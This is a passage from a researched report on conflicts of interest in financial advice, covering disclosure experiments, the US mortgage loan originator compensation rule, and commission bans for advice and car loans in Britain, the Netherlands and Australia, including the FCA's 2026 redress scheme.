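The people in the FTC experiment read forms on their own. In a real sale the customer also talks to an adviser, who may give different advice after disclosing a conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by having people guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it more closely. They earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some guessers were told that their adviser wanted a high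 guess.

Disclosure made the biased advice worse. Advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated more when guessers knew how they were paid, and those guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

A made-up example shows how disclosure can leave someone worse off. Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict of interest says $23, and the guesser takes off $1 out of ordinary caution and guesses $22. When the conflict is disclosed, the adviser says $27. The guesser is more suspicious and takes off $3, but still guesses $24. Disclosure raised the exaggeration by $4 but the discount by only $2, so the guess is $2 further from the truth.

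Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. The first is moral licence: advisers who have given fair warning feel freer to look after themselves. The second is strategic exaggeration: advisers who expect the other person to discount their advice raise the figure to compensate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms. Disclosure can also put customers under more pressure to follow advice they now trust less. Customers seldom seek a second opinion, partly because they don't want to insult their adviser.

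Choosing a mortgage differs greatly from guessing the value of a jar of coins. A broker may depend on referrals, face penalties for bad advice or compete with other brokers, and any of these could limit the exaggeration. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar coin-jar experiment but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

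Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review the disagreement and argue that many of the favourable results would not carry over to real life, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor or broker with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe the advice, and customers may find that harder to discount. Cain co-wrote the original study, so he has a stake in this debate. His objection is reasonable, but it also applies to his own experiments, since their advisers knew that they gained from a wrong answer.

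The coin-jar results are therefore good evidence that disclosure can backfire, but they don't show how often it does among brokers. For mortgages, the effect would depend on whether brokers who disclose a premium then push for a larger one, which neither the FTC experiment nor the coin-jar studies measured.

### Showing prices instead

Lacko and Pappalardo thought a better policy would focus on what the borrower pays. They suggested clearer cost figures and a warning that neither brokers nor lenders necessarily offer their cheapest loan. If regulators wanted to mention compensation, the form could say that brokers and lenders both earn more when the borrower accepts a higher rate or higher fees. That would remove the unequal treatment of brokers, though the experiment did not include such a warning.

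Lacko and Pappalardo then worked on the cost figures themselves. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), they interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers at length and tested existing and prototype forms on more than 800 others. The FTC reported that better forms significantly improved people's ability to recognise what a loan would cost.

HUD returned to the subject in 2008, during the foreclosure crisis, and this time completed a rule. The rule required lenders and brokers to use a standard three-page Good Faith Estimate from January 1, 2010. The first page gave the main loan terms and the total estimated closing costs, and the last page had a chart for comparing offers. Lenders could no longer raise their own charges at closing, except in limited circumstances, so borrowers could rely on the figures when comparing offers.

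The form still showed the yield spread premium, but not by that name. According to the FDIC's *Supplemental Information*, a bank regulator's summary, the broker had to list it as a "credit" to the borrower for the interest rate chosen and subtract it from the origination charge. HUD had also wanted every form to include a table showing what the borrower would pay at closing with a higher or lower interest rate. People who tested the form liked this table more than any other part, but HUD's final rule let lenders and brokers leave it blank.

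In HUD's tests of the new form, people picked the cheapest loan nine times out of ten, whether it came from a lender or a broker (HUD 2008). The FTC's control groups, who saw no premium, did about as well. Yet the new form described the premium in much the same words as the two-page version from 2003, with which only 72 percent had identified the cheaper loan. The layout may have made the difference, or the tests may have been easier. The results at least suggest that a form can include the broker's premium without confusing most people if it makes the total price easy to find and compare.

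Borrowers can choose between two similar loans if they know the total price of each, but not if they know only that one lender will pay the broker $3,100, because that lender's loan may still be the cheapest available. They have to work out how far the payment has affected the broker's advice, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that people do this badly. Users who see a "Sponsored" label in an AI chat have the same problem if they can't also see the prices of the alternatives.

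Price disclosure also has a weakness, because borrowers need at least two offers to compare. Among the people in the 2003 experiment who had recently taken out a mortgage, 28 percent had contacted only one lender or broker. A warning about the broker's pay might prompt someone with a single offer to look for another.

HUD's form had little time to affect how brokers used the premium, because fifteen months after it became compulsory, a federal rule barred lenders from paying brokers more for loans with higher interest rates.

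## The US ban on pay tied to loan terms, 2011 to 2026

The federal rule against paying loan originators more for higher-rate loans took effect on April 1, 2011. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the mortgage lending rules, chose a ban after its attempt at disclosure had much the same problems as HUD's.

### From disclosure to a ban

At hearings in 2006, consumer advocates urged the Federal Reserve to ban the yield spread premium. In January 2008 the Fed instead proposed that borrowers sign an agreement before applying for a loan. The agreement would state the broker's total pay, and no lender could pay the broker more than that amount. It would also include a warning that the borrower ultimately bore the whole cost and that a payment from the lender could influence the broker's advice.

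The Federal Reserve's *Truth in Lending* (2010), which announced the ban, reports that people who read a draft of this agreement in one-on-one interviews often concluded that brokers cost more than lenders, which was not necessarily true. Lacko and Pappalardo had found a similar bias in their experiment. Many interviewees also still believed that the broker would serve their best interests, although they had read about the conflict in the draft. The agreement also posed a practical difficulty, because a firm may lend its own money on one loan and act as a broker on the next, so it might not know at the time of signing which role it would play.

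The Federal Reserve withdrew the plan in July 2008 and proposed a ban on the payments themselves in August 2009. Before it finished that rule, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, a financial reform law with a similar ban and some stricter provisions. The Federal Reserve still issued its own rule in September 2010. It argued that waiting to write a single rule to carry out the Act would prolong the practices Congress wanted to end.

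### What the 2011 rule forbids

The rule applies to loan originators, including lenders' own loan officers as well as brokers. According to *Comment for 1026.36*, the CFPB's official commentary on the current rule, even someone who only refers a borrower to a particular lender can be an originator if paid to do so. The commentary defines an originator as a person or an organisation. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, wants regulators to specify whether AI can do an originator's work, according to MBA NewsLink's *Advocacy Update*. The rule covers ordinary mortgages but not home-equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow repeatedly against a house.

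The central provision bars anyone from paying an originator according to a loan's terms. The one exception is that pay can be a percentage of the amount borrowed, as long as the percentage is the same for every loan. An originator paid 1 percent earns $2,000 on a $200,000 loan, whether the interest rate is 6 or 8 percent, and $2,500 on a $250,000 loan. Under the Federal Reserve guide to the rule, a lender can set a minimum and maximum payment, such as 1 percent but at least $1,000 and at most $5,000. The lender cannot pay 2 percent on loans between $200,000 and $300,000 and 1 percent on larger ones.

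The ban covers cuts to an originator's pay as well as increases. If a borrower negotiates a lower rate and the lender agrees, the lender must absorb the cost and cannot deduct it from the originator's pay.

Borrowers can still accept a higher rate in exchange for lower closing costs. In the guide's example, the originator receives $1,000 for a loan at 5 percent. The same loan at 6 percent generates a premium of $3,000, but the originator still keeps only $1,000 and must put the other $2,000 towards the borrower's closing costs. Under the rule, borrowers should get full value for any premium above the originator's fixed pay, instead of the 35 cents or less on the dollar that Jackson and Burlingame estimated.

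Under another provision, if the borrower pays the originator directly, nobody else may pay the originator for that loan. This bans the combination of cash fee and premium that cost borrowers the most in Woodward and Hall's data.

### The steering ban and its safe harbour

A broker who deals with several lenders could still have a reason to steer. Each lender has to pay a fixed percentage whatever the terms of the loan, but one may pay 1 percent and another 2 percent. The rule addresses this with a separate ban on steering, which exempts loans that are in the borrower's interest. Mortgage FAQs' *Rationale for Anti-Steering Prohibition* (2017) gives the example of a borrower who probably qualifies for 4 percent from one lender but whose broker suggests 4.5 percent from another that pays the broker more. The broker breaks the rule unless the more expensive loan has some advantage for the borrower,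 such as lower closing costs.

It is hard to prove why someone recommended a loan, so the rule offers brokers a safe harbour, a set of steps that protects them from a charge of steering. For each type of loan that interests the borrower, such as a fixed-rate loan, the broker must present:

- the loan with the lowest interest rate
- the loan with the lowest total of points and origination fees
- the loan with the lowest rate among those without certain risky features, such as a penalty for early repayment, interest-only payments or a debt that can grow

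One loan may fit more than one of these descriptions. The broker must get offers from a significant number of the lenders it regularly works with, and must believe in good faith that the borrower is likely to qualify for the loans presented. A broker who presents more than three loans has to highlight the ones that fit the descriptions. A broker can also comply by directing the borrower to whichever available loan pays the broker least.

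The table shows how the safe harbour would work for a $200,000 fixed-rate loan, with made-up offers from four lenders.

| Loan | Interest rate | Points and fees | Early repayment penalty | Lender pays broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.00% | $3,000 | Yes | $2,000 |
| B | 6.25% | $3,000 | No | $2,000 |
| C | 6.75% | $500 | No | $3,000 |
| D | 7.00% | $1,500 | No | $4,000 |

The broker has to show the borrower loan A for its low rate, loan C for its low fees, and loan B because it has the lowest rate of the loans without a risky feature. The broker earns the most from loan D, but it would be hard to sell next to loan C, which is cheaper in every way.

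The safe harbour does less to stop the broker from favouring loan C over loan B for the extra $1,000. Loan C saves the borrower $2,500 at closing but costs about $66 more a month, so it becomes the worse choice after roughly three years. A broker who has shown all the required options can still recommend C to someone who plans to stay in the home for twenty years. The comparison also covers only lenders that the broker regularly uses. If those lenders all pay brokers well and charge borrowers a lot, all three options will be expensive.

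### The 2013 version

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the rule. The CFPB's final version, *Loan Originator Compensation Requirements Under the Truth in Lending Act* (2013), mostly took effect in January 2014. It kept the earlier rule's structure and closed several loopholes.

The bureau defined a term as "any right or obligation of the parties to a credit transaction", which covers much more than the interest rate. When a loan requires title insurance, for example, a broker cannot earn more if the borrower buys it from the broker's sister company.

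Lenders also cannot base pay on a proxy, meaning a factor that stands in for a loan term. A factor is a proxy if it consistently varies with a term over a large number of loans and the originator can add, drop or change it. Loans in one state may consistently carry higher rates than loans in another, but location would not normally be a proxy because a loan officer cannot change where the borrower's house is. If borrowers who choose a particular repayment plan pay higher rates, and the officer can influence that choice, a bonus for selling the plan would be prohibited.

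Pay based on profits was another possible loophole, since a lender earns more when its borrowers pay higher rates. The rule generally bars pay that depends on the profit from a loan or group of loans. It allows contributions to certain retirement plans, and it allows bonuses from mortgage profits if they make up no more than 10 percent of an originator's total pay. A loan officer who earns $90,000 in other pay could receive a profit bonus of up to $10,000. The limit does not apply to people who arranged ten or fewer loans in the previous twelve months.

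Renaming a payment does not get around the rule. Under the CFPB commentary, compensation includes prizes, trips, shares and any "processing fee" that the originator keeps. In one of its examples, a brokerage charges every borrower $25 for a credit report. If the report costs the brokerage between $15 and $35 depending on the month, the $10 it keeps when the cost is $15 is not compensation. If the cost never exceeds $15, the $10 is a markup and counts as compensation.

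The bureau was more lenient than Congress on upfront charges. The Dodd-Frank Act would generally have stopped borrowers from paying upfront points or fees, even to the lender, when someone else paid the originator, but it let the bureau grant exemptions. The bureau first proposed to allow points if lenders also offered a loan without them. It then worried that this would confuse people, so it exempted all such loans while it did more research.

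### Incentives that remain

Originators are still usually paid only if the loan closes. An originator who would earn $2,000 on a $200,000 refinancing earns nothing for telling the homeowner to keep the existing mortgage. The steering ban does not address this incentive, because it covers only the choice among new loans.

An originator paid a percentage of the loan amount also earns more when the customer borrows more. At 1 percent, a customer who borrows $250,000 instead of $200,000 brings the originator a one-time extra payment of $500, while the customer pays interest on the additional $50,000 for years. This incentive is much weaker than the one it replaced. On the April 2000 rate sheet, a broker could earn an extra $2,375 on a $100,000 loan by raising the rate by three quarters of a percentage point. To earn that much more at 1 percent, an originator would have to persuade the customer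 to borrow another $237,500.

The rule's largest gap is that it limits the originator's pay but not the margin of the creditor, the company that funds the loan with its own money or credit line. The creditor can sell a 6.75 percent loan to an investor for more than a 6.25 percent loan, and the rule does not apply to what the investor pays. The loan officer earns $2,000 either way, but the company earns more from the higher rate. The company also sets the prices, chooses the products and trains the staff.

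A brokerage firm has less freedom than a lender because the firm itself counts as an originator and cannot keep a larger premium when the borrower's rate is higher. The rule removes the loan officer's personal motive to charge more, but a lender that employs loan officers still has a reason to charge whatever borrowers will accept.

### What can be measured

There appears to be no clean estimate of how much the rule itself saved borrowers. It took effect nationwide on a single day, so there is no comparison group of similar borrowers it didn't cover. Home-equity lines of credit are exempt, but they are too different from ordinary mortgages to be a good control.

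The market had also changed before the ban. According to the CFPB, subprime loans and Alt-A loans, which required little proof of income, grew from almost $400 billion a year in 2003 to $1 trillion in 2006. Private investors stopped funding them in 2007. Many of the loans that had exposed borrowers to the worst steering therefore disappeared more than three years before the ban. HUD's new disclosure form also came into use fifteen months before the ban.

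The effect of the 2013 version of the rule is also hard to isolate, because its main provisions took effect on the same day in January 2014 as the ability-to-repay rule. That rule requires lenders to check that borrowers can afford their loans and discourages interest-only payments and other risky features. A drop in risky lending after either version took effect could easily have had causes other than the change in pay.

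Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo (2020), in *Paying Too Much?*, measured how much mortgage prices varied while the rule was in force by comparing borrowers with the same characteristics who took identical loans in the same market on the same day. A borrower at the 90th percentile of interest rates paid 0.54 percentage points more than one at the 10th, a gap worth about $6,500 in upfront costs on the average loan. Fixed differences between lenders explained little of the gap, and rates varied considerably even among customers of the same loan officer.

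A loan officer whose employer obeyed the rule did not earn more by charging one customer a higher rate than another, so commissions probably do not explain that variation in rates. Bhutta and colleagues found that borrowers who knew more about mortgages and shopped around got lower rates, much as Woodward and Hall's work on loans from 2001 would suggest. The data used by Bhutta and colleagues start after the ban, so they cannot show whether it narrowed the gap in rates between borrowers. But borrowers can evidently overpay by large amounts even without a broker who earns more from a higher rate. It may be enough that the lender gains from the higher rate and the borrower does not shop around.

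### The industry's objections

Lenders' most common complaint is that originators cannot take less pay to match a competitor. Suppose a loan officer who stands to earn $2,000 quotes a price, and the borrower returns with a rival offer that is $500 cheaper. The officer might be willing to give up $500 to keep the other $1,500, but the rule forbids it, so the employer must cover the $500 itself or lose the customer. Sexton (2026), in *Industry disappointed CFPB hasn't done more on LO comp, TRID*, quotes the mortgage lawyer Peter Idziak, who says this favours whoever quotes second. A rival who has seen the first lender's estimate can start with a lower price, and the first originator cannot take less pay to match it.

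The argument has some force, since the borrower in this example would benefit from the discount. The CFPB restricted such cuts to prevent evasion. An employer could set the standard commission at $2,500 and reduce it to $2,000 whenever a borrower bargained. The loan officer would then earn $500 more from everyone who accepted the first quote, which is effectively a yield spread premium. Allowing the cuts would benefit borrowers who collect several offers, but those who trust one adviser might well pay more. Requiring a written rival offer would make the discount harder to abuse, though it would still help only people who shop around.

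The rule already lets originators reduce their pay to cover certain unexpected increases in closing costs. Lenders also want to deduct from an originator's pay the cost of the originator's own mistakes, such as forgetting to disclose a fee. That change seems less risky, provided that discounts cannot be passed off as mistakes.

A second group of complaints concerns loans that earn little. At a commission of 1 percent, an $80,000 mortgage pays the originator only $800, although it may take as much work as a larger one. The rule permits a minimum payment or an hourly wage, so an employer can make small loans worthwhile for its staff. But the employer has to fund that pay, and small loans earn it less too.

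State housing agencies help people with modest incomes get loans, and they limit the interest and fees that lenders may charge. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, says these limits make it difficult to pay originators the standard commission, and lenders want permission to pay less on such loans. Lenders also want to vary pay for construction loans and reverse mortgages, which take longer and require more expertise. Jay Plum, an executive at Fifth Third Bank, compared the uniform approach to "spraying peanut butter", as quoted in JBizNews' *CFPB prioritizes Reg X, GSE streamline refis as LO Comp hopes fade*, a reposted HousingWire story. But he also thought that originators, "in their zeal for a deal", needed some restraint.

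Lower commissions on subsidised state agency loans could make more lenders willing to offer them. But a loan officer who earned $1,200 on a subsidised loan and $2,000 on an ordinary one would have a reason not to mention the subsidised loan, and the borrowers it was meant for might never hear of it. Paying an hourly wage for both would avoid this, but lenders would lose the sales incentive that most of them want.

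The Community Home Lenders of America, a group of smaller lenders, made a more sweeping proposal in August 2026. It asked the CFPB to apply the rule only to payments between separate companies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CHLA Uses Trump Mortgage Order To Renew Push For LO Comp Reform* (2026). A lender could then pay its own staff as it liked, while wholesale lenders would still have to pay brokers a fixed percentage. Broker groups support narrower reforms but have warned that removing the restrictions entirely could bring steering back.

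The community lenders say their plan would help with small loans and price matching, but taken literally it would also let a lender pay its loan officers more for loans with higher rates. The Justice Department's case against Countrywide concerned employees as well as outside brokers, so there is little reason to think steering happens only when a lender pays an outside company. Congress also wrote the ban on pay tied to loan terms into the statute, so the bureau may not be able to exempt all employees by regulation.

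### Attempts to loosen the rule

In March 2023 the CFPB opened a review of the rule under a law on regulations that affect small businesses, announced in its *Regulation Z's Mortgage Loan Originator Rules Review* (2023). After the administration changed in 2025, the bureau seemed likely to go further. That June it sent five early-stage proposals to the White House for review. Only the one on originators' pay was marked for complete repeal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CFPB Post-Crisis Mortgage Loan Pay Rule Eyed for Trump Rollback* (2025).

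The industry did not want a complete repeal, because it would have made the law stricter in some respects. Consumer Finance Monitor explained that the Dodd-Frank Act's own bans on pay tied to loan terms and on payment from both sides would remain, while the bureau's exemptions would disappear. A lender would no longer be able to pay its loan officer for a loan on which the borrower had paid upfront points, and a brokerage that charged the borrower directly would not be able to pay the employee who had arranged the loan.

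In March 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on access to mortgage credit that directed the bureau to reconsider many mortgage rules but did not mention originators' pay. By May the prospects for change appeared to be fading, according to the HousingWire story. One source said the bureau did not expect revising the rule to have a "meaningful" effect and lacked the staff time to pursue it. In June Elie Greenbaum, a senior adviser at the bureau, said the subject was not being ignored and invited comments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

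The bureau's agenda, published in July, listed the rule twice among its long-term actions, once for rescission and once for a general review, with no deadline for either. The bureau would weigh the rule's "limiting effects on price competition", as quoted in Financial Services Perspectives (2026), another law firm's blog. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the bureau had apparently come to see the value of its discretionary provisions and now preferred revising the rule to repealing it.

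Also in July, the bureau asked the public for ideas on carrying out the executive order. Its 22 questions covered the timing of loan disclosures, reverse mortgages and the borrower's right to cancel certain loans, according to MBA NewsLink's *Advocacy Update* (2026). Originators' pay was not among these topics, but the community lenders raised it in their reply.

In October 2026, Bob Broeksmit, president of the Mortgage Bankers Association, told its annual convention that the rule was on a new list of regulations the administration wanted to revise. He said it "isn't long for this world", but that the details would take months. Sexton reported that the bureau still had only an acting director, because the full Senate had not voted on the nominee, Brian Johnson. As of mid-October, the rule had not changed.

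The rule can also weaken if it isn't enforced. Idziak told Sexton that some lenders seem to be ignoring the restrictions on pay and that nobody is stopping them, which puts law-abiding competitors at a disadvantage. West Capital Lending has sued its larger rival loanDepot under the rule. loanDepot argues that a competitor has no standing to sue under a law meant to protect consumers (Martinez, 2026, *Loandepot, West Capital Lending to argue LO Comp Rule suit*). If the courts agree, enforcement will depend on regulators and on borrowers, who seldom know how their loan officer is paid.

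## Commission bans for financial advice and car loans, 2012 to 2026

The US mortgage rule forbids pay tied to a loan's terms but still lets a lender pay a broker for each loan that closes. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia went further with financial advice by banning all commissions from providers to advisers on certain products, so customers had to pay for advice themselves. Britain later adopted a narrower ban for car loans that resembles the US mortgage rule.

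| Ban | What it prohibits | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, investment advice, end of 2012 | Commissions from providers to advisers | Mortgages, life cover and products sold earlier |
| Netherlands, 2013 | Commissions on mortgages, life insurance, pensions and similar products | Car, home and other general insurance |
| Australia, 2013 | Commissions on investment and pension advice | Most life insurance, mortgages and products sold earlier |
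| Britain, car loans, 2021 | Commissions that rise with the interest rate the dealer sets | Flat commissions |

### Britain's Retail Distribution Review

The Retail Distribution Review, a set of rules that took effect on December 31, 2012, banned commissions for investment and pension advisers. Advisers now agree a fee with the customer, who can pay it directly or out of the investment. The rules also required advisers to hold a higher qualification, which makes it hard to isolate the ban's own effect.

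Recommendations changed as the regulator wanted. Europe Economics (2014), a consultancy that reviewed the reform for the regulator, found that sales fell for products that had carried high commissions and rose for those that had carried little or none.

The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later. Some left because of the new qualification. Much of the fall was at banks, which had other reasons to stop advising ordinary savers, including fines for bad advice.

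The advisers who stayed became more selective about clients. According to the Financial Advice Market Review (2016), a government and regulatory study, the share of advice firms that wanted new clients to have at least £100,000 to invest rose from 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. Over roughly the same period, the share of investment products that people bought without advice rose from about 40 percent to about two thirds.

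Fees explain much of this. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, put the average charge at 2.4 percent of the sum invested, plus 0.8 percent a year for continuing advice. Someone with £50,000 would pay £1,200 at the start and about £400 a year afterwards. At the same rate, someone with £10,000 would pay £240 at the start, enough for less than two hours of work at £150 an hour. Under the old system, commissions from large sales could pay for the time an adviser spent with people who had little money or bought nothing.

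Some people later regained access to advice. In the FCA's surveys, the share of adults who had taken regulated advice in the previous year rose from 6 percent in 2017 to 8 percent in 2020. Most people still went without advice, but that was also true before the ban, so the ban did not create the whole gap.

The rules also let advisers make their fee conditional on the customer going ahead. This mattered most for people who could give up a guaranteed company pension in exchange for a lump sum. The FCA held that most of them should keep the pension. An adviser who charged 2 percent on completion would earn £6,000 from a £300,000 transfer and nothing for recommending against it.

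Between April 2015 and September 2018, advisers recommended a transfer to 69 percent of the roughly 235,000 people they advised on defined-benefit pensions, according to FCA data from 2019. People who already want to transfer are more likely to seek advice, so the figure does not measure how much contingent fees, which customers paid only if they transferred, distorted the advice. The FCA nevertheless banned these fees in most cases from October 2020. A ban on payments from sellers did not cover them because they came from customers.

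### The Dutch and Australian bans

The Dutch ban followed a scandal over investment-linked insurance policies whose hidden costs had taken much of what customers paid in. It took effect in January 2013 and was extended to investment services a year later. It is broader than Britain's ban because it includes mortgages and life insurance.

Dutch banks and insurers that sell directly must also charge customers separately for advice. Otherwise, a bank could offer "free" advice and recover the cost through its interest rates, while an independent adviser would have to bill customers. A homebuyer now typically pays an adviser about €2,000 to €3,000. A fee of this size puts off fewer homebuyers than small savers, because homebuyers need a mortgage anyway and the fee is small next to the price of a house.

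Sales of Dutch life insurance fell steeply, but that does not prove that commissions had kept them high. The scandal had already damaged the product's reputation, and since 2008 savers had been able to get similar tax advantages from a bank account.

Australia's Future of Financial Advice reforms became compulsory in July 2013. They banned commissions on investment and pension products and required advisers to act in the client's best interests. But advisers could still receive commissions on products sold earlier and most commissions on life insurance, for which insurers often paid an adviser more than the customer's first-year premium.

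In 2014 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's financial regulator, published its *Review of Retail Life Insurance Advice*, which covered 202 pieces of advice. When the adviser received a large upfront commission, 45 percent of the advice failed to meet legal standards, compared with 7 percent when the adviser was paid in another way. Advisers chose how they were paid, and more careful ones may have avoided upfront commissions, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap.

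Australia responded by capping the commission instead of closing the exemption. The maximum upfront commission fell in steps from 80 percent of the first-year premium in 2018 to 60 percent in 2020, with up to 20 percent allowed in each later year of the policy. On a premium of A$2,000, an adviser who used to get 120 percent, or A$2,400, now gets at most A$1,200 upfront. An adviser also has to repay some or all of the commission if the customer drops the policy within two years, which makes switching customers between policies less profitable.

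In 2019 a royal commission into misconduct in the industry, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, condemned the remaining exemptions. Commissions on older investment products ended in January 2021. The life insurance exemption remained, partly because many people who would accept a commission included in their premium might refuse to pay a fee and go without cover.

Australia had about 28,000 financial advisers at the end of 2018 and fewer than 16,000 five years later. The median annual fee rose from A$2,510 in 2018 to A$3,529 in 2021, according to the research firm Adviser Ratings. Most of these changes came more than five years after the original ban. During the same period, the big banks left the advice business after the royal commission, and the government introduced exam and degree requirements. The ban on older commissions was only one of several causes, removing income that had kept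 some advisers in business.

The European Union also considered a ban. Since 2018, its rules have barred advisers who call themselves independent from keeping payments from product providers, known as inducements, but other advisers may generally accept them. In December 2022 Mairead McGuinness, then the EU's financial services commissioner, wrote that investment products with inducements cost small investors 35 percent more on average. Part of that difference pays for advice, so it does not measure overcharging. After opposition from banks, insurers and several governments, the Commission's 2023 proposal would have banned inducements only on sales without advice. The deal that governments and the European Parliament reached in December 2025 dropped this partial ban and relied on stricter tests of whether inducements harm customers, though countries can keep their national bans.

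### Two studies of commissions

National bans arrived together with exams, scandals and new legal duties, so the effect of pay is hard to isolate. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) comes closer to isolating it by sending trained people, posing as customers, to life insurance agents in India. They could buy term insurance, which pays out only if the holder dies within a set period, or whole-life insurance, which also builds up savings. A customer could get the same cover and more savings by buying a term policy and banking the money left over from the price of a whole-life policy, but agents were paid much more for selling whole-life policies.

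Agents recommended an unsuitable product with a high commission in 60 to 80 percent of visits. Customers who said they were interested in the suitable product received good advice more often, but most still did not receive it. Agents also tended to go along with customers' beliefs, even when they were wrong.

A rule introduced in July 2010 required agents to disclose their commission on policies linked to an investment fund. Agents then recommended those policies less often and moved to others that paid high commissions but required no disclosure. Some agents may have sincerely thought whole-life insurance was better, but this shift makes that a less convincing explanation, because the rule did not make the other policies any more suitable.

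The Indian customers would have been better off without the agents' advice. *Competition and Incentives in Mortgage Markets* (Robles-Garcia, 2019), a study of British mortgage brokers, explains why that isn't true of every market. Some lenders pay these brokers a higher commission than others, which can distort the recommendation. But brokers also bring customers to small lenders with few or no branches. Without brokers, many borrowers would go to a large bank nearby, and the large banks could charge more.

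Robles-Garcia used data on British mortgages and lenders' payments to brokers to model how borrowers choose lenders, how lenders set interest rates, and how lenders and brokers negotiate commissions. In the model's simulations, restrictions that take away brokers' services leave borrowers worse off, because the loss of competition outweighs the benefit of better choices. Commission limits that keep brokers in business make borrowers better off. Britain has never banned mortgage commissions, so these results are predictions that depend on how the model represents borrowers' choices.

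Whether a ban helps customers on average depends on how many stop using brokers. As an invented example, suppose a broker's wider choice of lenders saves each customer £600, but steering costs them £200 of that. A ban ends the steering, but some customers then go straight to their own bank. Those who stay with a broker gain £200, while those who leave lose the £400 they used to save. The average customer gains £50 if a quarter leave, but loses £100 if half leave. The gains and losses balance if a third leave.

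Hayne had recommended that Australian borrowers pay mortgage brokers themselves. The government feared that this would hand business back to the large banks, so it allowed commissions to continue and in 2021 imposed a duty on brokers to act in the borrower's best interests.

### How dealers set the interest rate on British car loans

Most British car buyers borrow, and the dealer usually arranges the loan. Before 2021 many lenders let the dealer choose the interest rate within a range and paid a larger commission for a higher rate. Some contracts set a minimum rate that the dealer could raise, while others set a high rate that the dealer could lower by giving up commission. These discretionary commissions worked much like the yield spread premium.

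A customer who repays a £10,000 car loan in equal monthly instalments over four years pays about £1,450 in interest at an annual percentage rate (APR) of 7 percent, and about £2,080 at 10 percent. If the lender gives the dealer half of the extra £630, the dealer earns £315 by choosing the higher rate. Under the decision rule in the first section, a dealer will choose the higher rate if they give the customer's loss less than half the weight they give their own pay.

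In March 2019 the FCA estimated that discretionary commission could be costing customers £300 million a year more than flat fees would. On a typical £10,000 loan over four years, the higher commission under one common type of contract could add about £1,100 in interest. The FCA banned discretionary commission from January 28, 2021, and expected the ban to save customers £165 million a year.

Later data show that the problem was worse before April 2014. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026), a briefing for analysts, gives an average APR of 13.6 percent on loans with discretionary commission from April 2007 to March 2014, against 8.3 percent on other car loans. From April 2014 the averages were 10.5 and 9.1 percent. On the £10,000 loan above, the earlier gap amounts to about £1,120 and the later one to about £290.

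Those averages do not account for differences between borrowers or cars. A dealer who sells old cars to people with weak credit will arrange expensive loans under any system of pay. The FCA made a more detailed comparison with flat-fee loans from 2017 to 2021 and estimated that customers lost, on average, the equivalent of 17 percent of their APR. By that estimate, a customer who paid 10.5 percent would have paid about 8.7 percent with a flat-fee loan.

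### The Supreme Court judgment of August 2025

The ban applied only to new loans. Customers with older loans went to court, and in October 2024 they won three cases in the Court of Appeal. They argued that the dealer owed them a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of undivided loyalty, and that a secret commission paid to someone who owes that duty amounts to a bribe. If they were right, lenders could owe customers the full commission on a vast number of loans, whether or not it had raised the interest rate.

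The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument on August 1, 2025. According to the press summary of *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), the dealer, the lender and the customer were each pursuing their own interests, and no reasonable onlooker would have thought otherwise. The dealer wanted to sell a car at a profit, and arranging a loan was part of making that sale. A dealer who offers to find the best deal has not promised to act altruistically, and trusting a dealer to find a good loan is different from trusting the dealer to set aside all self-interest.

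Some intermediaries who take hidden commissions could still be liable after the judgment. The court kept the civil claim of bribery and accepted that a fiduciary relationship can exist where someone has a duty to give disinterested advice. The dealers had no such duty. Someone who sells advice as a separate service and tells customers it is impartial would be in a weaker position than the dealers.

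One of the three borrowers, Marcus Johnson, won on another ground, under the Consumer Credit Act, which lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. The lender, FirstRand, had paid the dealer a commission equal to 25 percent of the amount Johnson borrowed, or 55 percent of the interest and fees he was charged.

Johnson's documents also said that the dealer offered "products from a select panel of lenders", but FirstRand had the right to take or refuse each loan before any other lender saw it. Johnson had not read the documents, which counted against him. But the UK Supreme Court doubted that a lender could expect a commercially unsophisticated customer to read and understand such detail, and the important statements were not prominent. The court awarded him the commission plus interest.

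Failing to disclose a commission therefore does not always make a loan unfair in Britain. Fairness also depends on the size of the commission, the customer's sophistication, and any false impression the paperwork gives. Judging each loan on these factors is sensible, but it is slow when there are millions of cases.

### The redress scheme

The FCA decided to compensate borrowers through a single scheme, which the FCA (2026) confirmed on March 30. It covers loans made between April 6, 2007 and November 1, 2024 on which the lender owed the dealer or broker a commission. Borrowers can qualify if nobody properly told them about any of these arrangements:

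- a discretionary commission
- a commission of at least 39 percent of the total cost of credit and 10 percent of the loan
- a contract that gave one lender exclusivity or the right of first refusal

Loans do not qualify if they were interest-free, if the commission was very small, or if the dealer never used the power to raise the rate. That leaves about 12.1 million loans. Discretionary commission is by far the most common reason loans qualify, affecting about 10.6 million loans in lenders' data, or 34 percent of all loans made in the period.

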